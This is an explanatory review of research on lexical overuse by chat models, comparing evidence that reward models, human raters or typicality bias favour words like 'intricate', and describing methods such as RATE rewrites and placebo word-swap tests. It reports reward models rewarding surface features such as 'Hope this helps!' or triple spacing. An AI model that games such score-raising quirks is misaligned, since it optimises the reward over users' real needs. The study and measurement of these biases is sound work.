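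The loop also makes the rival explanations harder to tell apart. A word that first spreads because of a reward can end up in the SFT examples for the next model. Researchers who compared that model before and after preference tuning would find the word already in use after SFT, and might conclude that rewards played no part. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) studies how trained habits spread between contexts, with goblins as one test case. A small model generated the SFT examples under a prompt that combined a line from the Nerdy instructions with an order to always mention a goblin. A design like this teaches the habit by imitation alone, so it can help separate the effect of the examples from that of the reward.

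### Searching a newer reward model for biases

The four reward models in the jargon experiment date from 2024, and some of their successors are much less affected by style. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) explains that the RM-Bench benchmark tests whether a reward model can judge substance when two answers differ in style. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) reports that two of the four models score 49.3% and 42.1% on the hardest part of RM-Bench, where guessing would score about 50%. Skywork-V2-8B, a newer model in the same series, scores 86.5%. However, RM-Bench doesn't test vocabulary separately, so a model with a good score may still favour particular words.

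Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, searched Skywork-V2-8B for biases without deciding beforehand what to look for. They wrote 20 topics, such as Python debugging and dream interpretation, and generated user questions for each. The search then worked in rounds:

1. Six language models answer the questions, and Skywork-V2-8B scores the answers.
2. Another language model reads the answers with their scores and proposes features that might raise the score.
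3. A rewriting model adds each feature to existing answers while changing as little else as possible.
4. The search keeps the features that raise the reward model's score most and please an LLM judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, least.
5. A language model proposes variations on the survivors, and the process repeats from the third step.

In the final test, Wang and colleagues tried the seventeen best candidates on new questions, using three different rewriting models. For each candidate, they measured the average change in score and the percentage of pairs in which the judge chose the version with the feature. Ten candidates had statistically significant results on both measures.

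One of the 17 concerns vocabulary directly. When users asked the model about its consciousness, the search suggested that Skywork-V2-8B favoured answers with technical terms and concepts from cognitive psychology. The judge chose the version with the terms in only 21 to 29% of pairs. The reward model's preference was not consistent across rewriting models. Its score rose by 2.22 points when GPT-5 mini did the rewriting, but by only 0.42 with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.24 with Grok 4.1 Fast. Under the Bradley-Terry model, these increases correspond to preference shares of 90%, 60% and 56%.

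Wang and colleagues counted a bias as real only if at least two of the three rewriters supported it, and they corrected for having tested 17 candidates. The resulting p-value was 0.57, above their threshold of 0.01. Without the correction it would have been about 0.03, so a small preference remains possible. The large effect with GPT-5 mini may well come from something else that this rewriter changed, a common problem with rewriting.

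Two other candidates have a firmer basis:

- On the same questions about consciousness, Skywork-V2-8B gave 1.5 to 2.2 points more to answers with short technical explanations in brackets. One rewritten answer glosses "computer program" as "software algorithm". The judge disliked these additions, choosing them in 26 to 39% of pairs.
- On Python questions, answers that ended with "Hope this helps!" scored about 0.9 points higher with all three rewriters, while the judge was exactly indifferent at 50%.

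"Hope this helps!" is the clearest example of a fixed wording that raises a reward model's score. All the rewriters had to add the same three words, which left little room for other changes. The score rose by 0.9 points, which corresponds to a preference share of about 71%, while the judge had no preference. This closely resembles what the reward-model view describes, except that the judge was a language model and not a group of people.

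The effect of a given feature on the reward model's score also varied greatly by topic. Wang and colleagues found that the model often gave higher scores to answers with three spaces between words. This spacing added 2.37 points when a user wanted support for a conspiracy theory but subtracted 3.68 when a user wanted a workplace email. If the effects of words vary in the same way, a word's average effect across many topics could be close to zero even though it raises the score considerably in some of them.

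Wang and colleagues found no general preference for ornate words, but this is only weak evidence against one. Their first set of proposals depends on features that occur in some of the sampled answers, and in a trial with biases they had planted, this step worked best when a feature was neither very rare nor nearly universal. Later rounds can reach rarer features by varying earlier proposals. For example, none of the sampled answers contained triple spacing, but the search found it by varying a proposal about typing errors. The search could still miss a single word like "intricate" if no earlier proposal led to it. Wang and colleagues also point out that a chat model may never learn some of these biases, because it rarely writes in the favoured way to begin with. This applies much more to triple spacing than to formal words, which chat models already use.

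### Scores that follow the style of particular models

A reward model might also favour a whole style of writing, not just certain words. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested whether reward models give higher scores to text that resembles a particular language model's output.

They first needed a measure of resemblance. For an answer y to a prompt x, let s_m(y | x) be the log-probability that language model m assigns to the answer, divided by the answer's length in bytes. This is high for any predictable text, so they subtracted the median value for a panel of other models:

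Δs_m(x, y) = s_m(y | x) − median of s_p(y | x) over the other models p

A high value means that the answer is more natural for model m than for the other models. Fein and colleagues calculated this value for ten language models on 4,800 answers that 24 models wrote to real users' questions. They then correlated the values with the scores from five reward models.

The table gives the correlations Fein and colleagues report for three of the ten styles. A positive number means that answers closer to that model's style tended to score higher.

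| Reward model | Qwen2.5-7B style | Llama 3.1 8B style | Llama 2 7B style |
|---|---|---|---|
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.27 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.25 | 0.19 | −0.21 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.24 | 0.17 | −0.12 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.37 | 0.10 | −0.12 |
| DeBERTa (2023) | 0.18 | −0.01 | 0.16 |

Skywork-Llama-8B is the reward model that Wang and colleagues also searched. Ignoring sign, the correlations averaged only about 0.1 across the ten styles. Squaring a correlation gives a rough estimate of how much of the variation in the ranking of answers is associated with style, here about 1%. For individual styles, the correlations reached 0.2 to 0.4 in size, or 4 to 16% of the variation.

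All five reward models favoured the style of Qwen2.5-7B, a chat model made by Alibaba. Fein and colleagues suggest that reward models pick up the styles of the language models that wrote the answers in their training data. The table fits this explanation better than the idea that a reward model mainly favours the style of the model it was built from. For instance, Skywork-Qwen-8B is built on Qwen3-8B, but its scores correlated only 0.06 with that model's style, compared with 0.17 for Llama 3.1's.

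These correlations don't prove that style itself raises the score. Qwen2.5-7B may write good answers, in which case text that resembles its output would deserve higher scores. Style here also includes everything that makes a text more predictable to one model than to others, from formatting to sentence structure, and Fein and colleagues did not measure the contribution of individual words. They largely removed a reward model's length bias with a simple correction to its internal calculations, but they consider the sensitivity to style too entangled with content for such a fix.

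If the effect is real, overused words could pass from one model to the next without any input from raters. A chat model's answers, including its overused words, go into the preference data. A reward model learns from that data to score the style highly, and the next chat model learns the style from the reward model. The favoured style could then change as developers replace old answers with new ones. The four newer reward models in the table are neutral or negative towards Llama 2, released in 2023, and favour the more recent Llama 3.1, while the reward model from 2023 does the opposite. That would fit the finding that models from the same period overuse similar words. But the sample has only one old reward model, so the contrast may have another cause. That model also gives much higher scores to long answers, which alone could explain why it favours Llama 2.

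## The view that people and reward models favour plain, familiar words

In the jargon experiment, the human majority usually chose the plain version of an answer, and the reward models had no clear preference. A third view of lexical overuse is that people also prefer plain, familiar words to ornate ones, because they are easier to read, and that reward models learn this preference. If so, preference tuning should make a chat model's vocabulary plainer, and the overuse of words like "intricate" must have another cause.

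### Readers and needlessly long words

Many writers believe that long words impress. Oppenheimer (2006), in *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity*, asked 110 Stanford undergraduates whether they had ever used complicated language to make an essay sound more valid or intelligent, and 86.4% said yes. He then tested whether complicated language has that effect.

In the first experiment, he took excerpts from six personal statements for applications to graduate school in English literature. He made a highly complex version of each by replacing every noun, verb and adjective with its longest synonym in the Microsoft Word thesaurus, wherever a suitable one existed. For a moderately complex version, he replaced only every third such word. Seventy-one students each read one excerpt, decided whether to admit the applicant, and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. He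 counted rejections as negative, so scores could range from −7 to 7. The original excerpts averaged 0.67, the moderately complex ones −0.17 and the highly complex ones −2.1.

Automatic replacement can pick words that don't quite fit, so readers may have reacted to bad writing rather than to long words. To avoid this problem, Oppenheimer used two published translations of the same paragraph by Descartes. Two independent raters had judged one translation considerably more complex than the other. He told half of the readers that Descartes was the author and the other half that the author was anonymous.

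A third experiment did the opposite and replaced long words with shorter ones. Oppenheimer took 144 words from a sociology dissertation abstract, which he chose from 25 because it had the highest proportion of long words. He replaced each word of nine or more letters with its second-shortest synonym. Readers thought the author of the simplified version was more intelligent, which is the opposite of what we would expect if automatic replacement spoiled a text.

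The table shows the average ratings that Oppenheimer reports. The first row uses the admission scale, and the other rows use an intelligence scale from 1 to 7.

| Text | Readers | Simpler version | More complex version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal statements (original and highly complex) | 71, across all three versions | 0.67 | −2.1 |
| Descartes, named as author | 39, with the next row | 6.5 | 5.6 |
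| Descartes, author anonymous | | 4.7 | 4.0 |
| Sociology abstract | 85 | 4.80 | 4.26 |

Oppenheimer's explanation is processing fluency, or how easily a reader takes in a text. Earlier research had found that people tend to like or believe something more when it is easy to process. Readers who found an excerpt from the personal statements harder to understand also rated it lower. Controlling for this difficulty reduced the correlation between complexity and admission ratings from −0.24 to −0.14. The same analysis gave results in the same direction in the other two experiments, but they were not statistically significant.

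To test fluency directly, Oppenheimer kept the words the same and printed one of the statements in an awkward italic font. Readers rated its author's intelligence at 4.04, compared with 4.50 for the normal font. The effect reversed when the text was hard to read because the printer had run low on toner. Readers then gave the author 5.0, compared with 4.0 for a clean copy. Oppenheimer thinks readers overcorrected because they could see that the author was not to blame.

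The individual results are weaker than this pattern suggests. Oppenheimer reports a significant difference among the three versions of the personal statements, but the published test statistic, F(2, 70) = 2.46, gives a p-value of about 0.09, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The correlation of −0.24 is significant at that threshold, and the result for the sociology abstract has a p-value of almost exactly 0.05. The best evidence for the effect is that the results were in the same direction for three quite different kinds of text.

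Oppenheimer limits his conclusion to needless complexity. He accepts that a long word is sometimes the most precise one, and that experts may find their field's jargon easy to read. This helps to reconcile his results with the essay studies, in which essays with rarer words tended to get better marks. Skilled writers use rare words where they fit, while swapping in synonyms from a thesaurus can add words that don't.

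These texts are also very different from a chatbot's answer with one "underscore" in it. The highly complex statements had long synonyms throughout. Even the moderately complex ones, with a third as many replacements, did not differ reliably from the originals. A fluent reader probably doesn't stumble over "intricate", so fluency gives little reason to expect a penalty for it.

One study of chatbot answers is evidence against this view. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, gave language models hidden instructions about style. One instruction asked for "complex language, long words and technical terms", and another asked for short words, as if to a child. Paid raters scored the quality of the answers from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. Answers from models told to use complex language got slightly higher scores. A separate group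 rated how complex the answers seemed, and across all the answers, these ratings had a correlation of 0.53 with quality.

Those answers may simply have been better. When Hosking and colleagues checked a sample themselves, they found fewer factual errors in the more complex answers. Telling a model to write like an expert can change an answer's content as well as its vocabulary. The study therefore makes it harder to claim that raters generally dislike long words, but it doesn't show that they like them.

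### The first test of signature words

Juzek and Ward tested the best-known signature words, including "delves" and "underscores", on readers in 2024 and found no preference for them. The experiment that found a preference share of 52.4% came a year later.

They took PubMed abstracts of 70 to 100 words and had ChatGPT-3.5 write two new versions of each. For one version, the prompt listed four randomly chosen words from the 21 focal words, and ChatGPT had to keep revising until the abstract contained at least three focal words. For the other, it had to avoid all 21 focal words and 21 more that Juzek and Ward had identified in the same way.

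This produced 200 pairs. In well over half of them, the version with focal words had "delve" in its first sentence, as in "This article delves into". Too many of these could have given away the purpose of the study, so Juzek and Ward used 15 pairs with "delve" in the first sentence and 15 without, choosing the pairs of each kind whose two versions were closest in length. They also made 30 control pairs in which neither version had focal words.

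The participants were 201 people in India, recruited through Prolific, with an average age of 31. Each saw 20 pairs of abstracts and chose the one they preferred in each pair. Five pairs were critical, ten were controls, and the rest were a practice item and checks on language and attention. After exclusions for failed checks and implausibly fast answers, about three-fifths of the critical ratings remained, a total of 607, or about 20 per pair.

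Taken together, the critical ratings leaned slightly against the focal words, but the difference from the control pairs was not significant (p = 0.174). Juzek and Ward then separated the two kinds of critical pair in a regression, which they describe as exploratory because they had not planned it. The model's baseline, from the control pairs, was 0.500, an even split. The other coefficients show how far the share choosing the abstract without focal words departed from that:

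- For pairs with "delve" in the first sentence, the coefficient was 0.082 (p = 0.023), so about 58% of choices went to the abstract without focal words.
- For the other pairs, it was −0.017 (p = 0.651), so about 52% of choices went to the abstract with focal words.

The difference between the two groups was itself significant (p = 0.03). Juzek and Ward suspect that some participants had become wary of "delve".

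The first experiment's one clear result, a preference against the ornate version, seems to support the plain-word view. Its result for the other words gives that view less support. The share of about 52% was almost the same as in the later experiment, and 607 ratings were far too few to detect a preference that small. The two experiments are therefore consistent, and the first rules out only a strong preference for these words.

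Juzek and Ward also blame their own method. Forcing "surpasses" into an abstract that doesn't describe one thing exceeding another will make the abstract worse. The same objection applies to Oppenheimer's thesaurus replacements, so the awkward sentences could have hidden a mild liking for the words among readers.

### How reward models score common words

If reward models share people's preference for familiar words, they should score common words higher. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) tested this with ten open reward models in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*. They had each model score every possible one-token reply to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A token is a word or piece of a word that a language model handles as a unit, and each model's vocabulary contains about 128,000 or 256,000 of them. They then repeated the test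 with "best" and "worst" in place of "greatest".

They then compared the scores with each word's frequency in English. For most of the models, more common words scored higher. This may be because pleasant words tend to be more common and are better answers to a question about the best thing ever. Christian and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis, adjusting for how positive or negative each word is. The table shows how many of the ten reward models significantly favoured common words.

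| Question | Before allowing for sentiment | After allowing for sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| Best thing ever | 10 | 2 |
| Greatest thing ever | 8 | 5 |
| Worst thing ever | 7 | 8 |

Allowing for pleasant meanings removes most of the effect for "best" but none of it for "worst", so they explain at most part of the pattern. Christian and colleagues compare the remaining effect to the mere-exposure effect, people's tendency to like things more after seeing them often. They suggest that reward models inherit it from the language models they are built on, which learned to give common words a high probability.

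These results are weak evidence of whether reward models prefer "intricate" or "complex" in a long answer. In a one-word reply, the word is the whole content, so a higher score for "love" than for "gravel" reflects which answer is better, not which style is. A fair test of style would compare synonyms in the same sentence, where the meaning stays roughly constant. Reward models also learn from full answers, so a one-word reply is unlike most of what they were trained to score.

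The counts also don't measure the size of the effect. A regression over thousands of words can detect a very slight tendency, and a reward model that generally favours common words can still give very high scores to rare ones. One of the ten models, built on Google's Gemma 2, gave "felicity" a score of 4.47 and "love" 4.34. It also ranked "wonder" below "sonder", a word invented in 2012 for the realisation that every passer-by has a life as vivid as one's own.

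### A preference for typical text

The largest body of evidence for a preference for familiar text comes from ratings of full answers. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue that people who rate answers have a typicality bias, meaning they favour conventional, predictable text. They propose this bias as an explanation for mode collapse, chat models' tendency to give much the same answer repeatedly. For example, when they asked a chat model five times for a joke about cars, it told the same one about a flat tyre each time.

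To measure typicality, Zhang and colleagues use the probability that a base model gives to an answer. This should be higher for typical text. They then write the reward for an answer y to a prompt x as:

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α ln π_ref(y | x) + ε(x)

Here r_true is the answer's true usefulness, π_ref(y | x) is its probability under the base model, ε is noise, and α measures the typicality bias. If α is positive, the more typical of two equally useful answers gets the higher reward.

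Zhang and colleagues estimated α from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings. They used two large base models to calculate each answer's average log-probability per token, then fitted the Bradley-Terry formula to see whether this average predicted which answer people rated more helpful.

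The estimates of α were positive, at 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of 0.07. An advantage of one standard deviation in typicality multiplied the odds of the higher rating by 1.42 to 1.47. That corresponds to a preference share of about 59%, well above the 52.4% in Juzek and Ward's experiment. But one standard deviation is a large difference here. The coefficients imply that it is about 0.6 units of log-probability per token, so the average token in the more typical answer was about 1.8 times as probable as in the less typical one.

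In four other preference datasets, the chosen answer was the more probable one in 54 to 62% of pairs, depending on the dataset and the base model. Zhang and colleagues treat this as further evidence about human raters, but GPT-4 made the choices in one of these datasets, and another mixes sources. They also did not match the answers for correctness in these comparisons, so some of the chosen answers may have been more accurate as well as more typical.

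Two equally correct answers in HelpSteer may still differ in clarity or completeness, and a base model may assign the clearer or more complete one a higher probability. The main regression also has no term for length. Longer answers often have a higher average log-probability, because later words are easier to predict from what came before, and raters tend to like length for its own sake. The HelpSteer result is therefore good evidence that typical answers get better ratings, but weaker evidence that typicality is the reason.

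Language models that act as judges prefer typical text less consistently. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) tested two families of open models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, at the base, SFT and DPO stages. At each stage, the model compared 200 pairs of short stories written by the other family. With length held constant, OLMo-2's judges slightly favoured the more predictable story at every stage, but the preference was statistically clear only for the base model. Zephyr's judges showed no such preference. Training hardly changed the results for either family. Nik Khah and Bahreini calculate that it could have raised the probability of choosing the more predictable story by at most 2.7 percentage points on an average pair.

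*Who Judges Matters* (2026) reports a stronger link between probability and preference. LLM judges tend to favour answers from their own model family, and controlling for the probability the judge assigns to each answer reduces this preference by 61%. This measure uses the judge's own predictions instead of a base model's. The paper does not establish whether the probability causes the preference.

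### Whether a rare word can be typical

Typicality bias seems to make lexical overuse harder to explain. Zhang and colleagues work out what preference tuning would do to a model if their formula for the reward were right. Training normally includes a penalty for straying too far from the starting model, with a strength called β. They take the base model as the starting point, and the ideal result of training is then:

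π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^γ × exp(r_true(x, y) / β), where γ = 1 + α/β

For two equally useful answers, the second factor is the same, so training raises the ratio of their probabilities to the power γ. Suppose two answers differ only in one word, and the one with "complex" is five times as probable under the base model as the one with "intricate". If α equals β, γ is 2, and the answer with "complex" will be 25 times as probable under the trained model. Training would therefore make "intricate" much rarer, but early chat models used it more often.

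Part of the answer is that a word can be rare overall but likely in a particular place. "Underscores" was rare in PubMed before chat models, but most sentences have no place for it, and it may be quite probable after "This finding". Likewise, "crucial" is an obvious way to continue "plays a", although much less common in English than "big". A word's typicality depends on how likely it is compared with the other words that could fit at that point in the sentence.

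A preference for typical text could therefore promote stock formal phrases. This could help explain the overuse of some more ordinary words, such as "additionally", "highlight" and "crucial". The preference could also make a word more frequent indirectly. If training led a model to end more paragraphs with a remark on why something matters, the model would have more occasions to use "underscores".

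This explanation works less well for a word that is rarely the most common choice even where it fits. If people write "highlights" more often than "underscores" after "This finding", a base model should do the same, and typicality bias would then widen the gap. Yet Llama Instruct used the verb "underscore" 29 times as often as Llama Base did. Making the base model's likeliest words even likelier could produce such a rise only if "underscore" was already the top choice in many places, or if Instruct wrote far more sentences where the word fits.

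Juzek and Ward (2024) compared base and chat versions of Llama. The table gives their figures for Llama 2. Higher numbers mean that the abstracts were less predictable to the model.

| Abstracts | Llama 2 Base | Llama 2 Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 1.616 | 1.051 |
| Rewritten by ChatGPT-3.5 | 1.633 | 0.886 |

ChatGPT's abstracts were slightly less predictable to the base model than the human ones, so a preference for text that is typical for a base model would not favour them. They were more predictable only to the chat model, and typicality bias alone does not explain why that model's later training favoured this particular style.

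The conflict between typicality and ornate words is also smaller than the formula suggests. The theory uses the log-probability of the whole answer, but Zhang and colleagues estimated α from the average per token, which a single word barely changes in a long answer. If a word is ten times less probable than its synonym, and nothing else changes, using it in a 200-token answer lowers the average by ln(10)/200, or about 0.012. With α estimated at 0.57, this lowers the reward by about 0.007 points, and the version with the rarer word would still win 49.8% of comparisons.

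If the same coefficient applied to the whole answer's log-probability, the rarer word would lower its score by 1.3 points, and the answer containing that word would win only 21% of comparisons. Juzek and Ward's experiments don't suggest such a strong aversion. Their participants chose the abstract with "delve" about 42% of the time, even though it contained at least two other focal words.

Averaging has the same effect on the trained model. In the example with "complex" and "intricate", γ for a 200-token answer falls from 2 to 1.005, and the ratio between the two versions rises only from 5 to about 5.04. This calculation assumes that a relationship found between whole answers also holds when one word changes, which nobody has tested. If it does, raters can like typical answers and still slightly prefer ornate words. A preference share of 52.4% corresponds to about 0.1 points, enough to offset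 the typicality penalty for roughly fifteen such words.

Some evidence also casts doubt on whether preference tuning makes chat models predictable. Nik Khah and Bahreini used a base model from each of two families to measure how surprising the other family's stories were. SFT made OLMo-2's stories 9.2% less surprising per token and Zephyr's 24.9% less. After DPO, the reductions were slightly smaller, at 7.0% and 24.0%. If raters' taste for typical text were the main cause, the stories should have become more predictable during DPO, but in these two families nearly all of the change came earlier, during SFT.

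## Is it the word that raises the score, or what comes with it?

Answers that contain "intricate" often differ in other ways from answers that don't. They may be longer, more formal or more cautious, or they may use different kinds of sentences. A rater or reward model that prefers them may be responding to any of these differences. The three views of lexical overuse all make claims about words, but most of the evidence for them comes from comparing whole texts.

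### What else differs in each kind of comparison

Researchers have used five kinds of comparison, and each leaves some difference besides the feature under test.

| Comparison | Example | What else can differ |
|---|---|---|
| Tell a model to use listed words | Juzek and Ward, 2024 | Awkward sentences, and where the words appear |
| Pick the versions with the most and fewest candidate words | Juzek and Ward, 2025 | Sentence structure, emphasis and detail |
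| Compare existing answers that do and don't contain a word | OpenAI's audit of "goblin" | Anything that tends to occur alongside the word |
| Have a language model add a feature to an answer | Wang and colleagues, 2026 | Anything else the model changes as it rewrites |
| Score one word as a complete answer | Christian and colleagues, 2025 | The meaning of the word |

If a model has to use a listed word, readers may reject the sentence because it is clumsy, not because they dislike the word. Letting the model write freely and comparing the versions with the highest and lowest scores avoids this problem, but a score that adds up many words can hide opposite reactions to individual ones. In Juzek and Ward's later experiment, participants chose the high-score version 54.5% of the time when it did not contain "nuanced", but only 46.6% of the time when it did. The overall figure was 52.4%, which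 is consistent with about 8 of the 30 pairs containing the word. Juzek and Ward noticed the split only afterwards, so it could be chance. If it is real, the average is a poor guide to how readers feel about any particular word.

Comparing existing answers is the easiest method and the least reliable. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with reviews. If the negative reviews in a collection also contain more typos, a reward model that penalizes typos but ignores tone will still give the positive reviews a higher average score. Collecting more reviews doesn't help, because the typos and the negative tone still occur together.

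Reward models may be especially prone to this kind of confusion. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that they rely on several correlated surface features that each carry some information about quality. If developers correct for one feature, training can shift towards another. A reward model that scores text higher when it contains "intricate" may therefore be responding to a feature that often accompanies the word, and a penalty on the word might only promote a different formal word.

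Christian and colleagues found that reward models tend to score common words higher, which also matters for the other designs. "Intricate" is much rarer than "complex", so replacing "complex" with "intricate" could lower the score because the new word is rarer and raise it because it is more formal.

### Rewriting twice

When a language model rewrites an answer to add a feature, it usually changes other things too. For example, Reber and colleagues found that GPT-4o almost always corrects typing errors, even when told to change only the feature. Comparing the original with the rewrite therefore measures the combined effect of the feature and the corrections.

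Their method, the Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimator (RATE), deals with this by rewriting twice:

1. Take an answer without the feature and have a language model add it.
2. Have the same model remove the feature from its own rewrite.
3. Score both rewrites, and subtract the score of the version without the feature from the score of the version with it.

If the answer already has the feature, the model removes it and then puts it back. The calculation uses only the scores of these two rewrites. Both have been through the model, so its usual corrections should be in both and cancel out.

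Write R for the reward model's score. Each answer y then gives a difference δ:

- If y lacks the feature: δ = R(add(y)) − R(remove(add(y)))
- If y has the feature: δ = R(add(remove(y))) − R(remove(y))

The estimate is the average of δ over all the answers.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the word "intricate" adds 0.1 points by itself, and that the rewriting model also tidies up the text, which adds 0.5.

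| Original answer | Score of original | After first rewrite | After second rewrite | Estimate from one rewrite | RATE estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lacks "intricate" | 2.0 | 2.6 (word added) | 2.5 (word removed) | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Has "intricate" | 2.3 | 2.7 (word removed) | 2.8 (word restored) | −0.4 | 0.1 |

With one rewrite, the tidying raises the word's estimated effect when the model adds the word and lowers it when the model removes the word. These errors would cancel if half of the answers had "intricate" to begin with, but signature words are rare in most text. If nine answers in ten lack the word, the average estimate from one rewrite is 0.5 points, five times the true effect. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the estimate implies a preference share of 62%, while the true effect implies about 52%.

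Reber and colleagues tested RATE on whether a film review starts with a vowel, which should not affect its score. They added typing errors only to the reviews that did. One of these reviews scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant but also corrected the errors, and the score rose to −5.6. When GPT-4o rewrote it again to start with a vowel, the score stayed at −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite would suggest that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points. RATE compares the two rewrites instead and gives the correct answer of zero. As the researchers added more errors, the estimates from single rewrites and from simple averages got worse, but RATE's stayed close to zero.

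Simple averages also gave much larger effects than RATE for length, complexity and helpfulness in real reward models. Reber and colleagues suggest that reward models' well-known bias towards long answers may be mainly an artefact of such averages. Simple averages may also overstate the effect of formal words, because complex answers are likely to contain more of them.

RATE is reliable if the rewriting model makes the same unintended changes whether it adds the feature or removes it, and if those changes affect the score independently of the feature. Both assumptions are plausible for typing errors, but the first is doubtful for ornate words. A model told to add "intricate" to a paragraph may make the whole paragraph more formal, and the same model told to remove the word may make the paragraph plainer. These changes would not cancel, so their effect would be included in RATE's estimate of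 the word's effect. Bharadwaj and colleagues' comparison of jargon with plain language, which also used two rewrites, has the same weakness.

To test a single word, a program can replace "complex" with "intricate" and leave the rest of the answer unchanged, so no language model has to rewrite it. RATE is more useful for features that a simple replacement can't isolate, such as formality.

### Using several rewriting models

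Another way to deal with a rewriting model's habits is to use several models with different habits. Suppose one model tends to add a concrete example whenever it edits an answer, and reward models give higher scores to answers with examples. Every feature this model adds will then seem to raise the score. If two other models add the same feature without adding examples and the score doesn't rise, the feature is probably not responsible.

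Wang and colleagues compared original answers with single rewrites, but they used three rewriting models from different companies. They also used GPT-5 mini to check the pairs. For 16 of their 17 candidate biases, it detected the intended feature in at least 91% of the rewrites. It scored the vast majority of pairs 9 or 10 out of 10 for changing little else.

These checks did not catch everything. Rewrites meant to add vocabulary from cognitive psychology did so 96% of the time, yet the effect of that vocabulary on the score depended heavily on which model did the rewriting. A researcher who had used only GPT-5 mini would have reported a strong preference for technical words, based on pairs that seemed good.

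Agreement between rewriting models is also weaker evidence if the models tend to make similar changes. Chat models from the same period overuse many of the same words, so three of them might well make a text more formal in similar ways. Wang and colleagues accept that they can't guarantee the rewrites change only the feature being tested.

### How much ordinary rewording changes a score

Even a clean swap is hard to interpret alone, because reward models can react to changes of wording that should make no difference. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, measured how strong these reactions are using RewardBench, a test that gives a better and a worse answer to each question. They changed the questions and answers in 28 ways that should not affect which answer is better, and checked how often eleven models, including seven ordinary reward models and GPT-4o, still picked the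 better one.

The table shows the results for some of the changes, leaving out questions on mathematics and programming. A negative number means that accuracy improved.

| Change to the question and both answers | Drop in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Delete one word from each | −1 to 4 |
| Paraphrase | 7 to 16 |
| Translate into Spanish and back, five times | 5 to 21 |
| Replace letters with near-identical characters | 9 to 39 |

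In one example, a reward model with 27 billion parameters reversed its preference after only a few words changed. Wu and colleagues also found that some changes hardly affected accuracy but drastically altered the scores.

Deleting one word lowered accuracy only slightly, so most single-word changes probably don't reverse a clear preference. The paraphrases changed much more than a few words. For a question about ocean animals, one answer began as "Common ocean animals include sharks, whales, and dolphins." The paraphrase was "The ocean is home to a variety of creatures, including sharks, whales, and dolphins," which uses 14 words instead of 8 and adds a stock phrase. Some of the drop in accuracy after paraphrasing may be a reasonable response to worse or wordier answers.

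Another experiment found almost no effect from paraphrasing. Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, tested whether reward models can identify which answer suits a particular user. Paraphrasing all the answers changed the accuracy of six reward models by at most 2.1 percentage points. Wu and colleagues also tested one of these models, InternLM2-20B. Its accuracy fell from 88.2% to 80.3% with paraphrasing in their test, but rose slightly, from 59.7% to 60.0%, in *Personalized RewardBench*.

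The two results conflict less than they seem to. Suppose that paraphrasing reverses a share f of a model's choices, and that right and wrong choices are equally likely to be reversed. Accuracy then falls from a to:

a − f(2a − 1)

For InternLM2-20B, a drop from 88.2% to 80.3% implies that f, the rate of reversals, is about 10%. At a starting accuracy of 59.7%, the same rate would lower accuracy by only about 2 points, because many wrong choices would become right ones. Accuracy on a difficult test can therefore stay stable even if the scores are unstable. The methods also differed, since Ma and colleagues left the questions unchanged and used another model for the paraphrases.

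Training can make reward models less sensitive to wording. Wu and colleagues trained one to give similar scores to an answer and its paraphrase. For ordinary chat questions, this cut the average loss of accuracy across all the changes from 15.3 to 7.9 points. They then used the reward model to select answers and to train a chat model, and an LLM judge generally preferred the results to those from a standard reward model. They didn't measure vocabulary. If rewards for particular words cause lexical overuse, a chat model trained with such a reward model should overuse fewer words, which would be fairly easy to check.

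A single swap proves little because scores change so readily. If replacing "complex" with "intricate" raises an answer's score by 0.3 points, the increase could be a reward for the word, or almost any replacement could have changed the score by that much. Telling which requires making many neutral swaps as well and measuring how far they move the score.

### A clean word-swap test

The best test of whether the word matters would be a word-swap probe with a comparison group of neutral swaps, or placebos. It would need:

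- A fixed list of signature words. Researchers should choose the words because chat models overuse them, and finish the list before looking at any scores. If they try hundreds of words on a reward model and keep those that score well, some will be there by chance. The list should include ordinary words such as "crucial" as well as ornate ones.
- Synonyms that fit the sentence. People who don't know the purpose of the study should confirm that both versions sound natural and mean the same.
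- Swaps in both directions. A word that the original writer chose may fit better than any replacement. Half of the texts should therefore start with the signature word and half with its synonym.
- Placebo swaps between ordinary words. If "intricate" is two letters longer than "complex" and much rarer, the placebo should also replace a word with one that is slightly longer and much rarer, but that chat models don't overuse.
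- Many prompts and several reward models. Wang and colleagues' results varied by topic, so one kind of question isn't enough.
- Human ratings of the same pairs. Otherwise, a difference between people and reward models could come from a difference between the texts.

The effect of the signature words is then the average change in score from the signature swaps minus the average change from the placebo swaps. Both averages need many swaps. If ordinary replacements typically move a score by half a point in either direction, detecting an average effect of 0.1 points would take about 400 swaps of each kind by the usual statistical standards. Reward models can score that many in minutes. The human ratings would be the expensive part, since detecting a preference share of about 52% takes thousands of them.

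For example, suppose a user asks how long a torn knee ligament takes to heal. The answer includes the sentence "The knee has a complex structure, so a quick recovery is unlikely." The researchers make three altered copies of the answer, each with one replacement, and have a reward model score all four versions. The scores below are invented.

| Version | Score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Original sentence | 1.20 | |
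| "an intricate structure" | 1.45 | +0.25 |
| "a speedy recovery" | 1.05 | −0.15 |
| "is improbable" | 1.35 | +0.15 |

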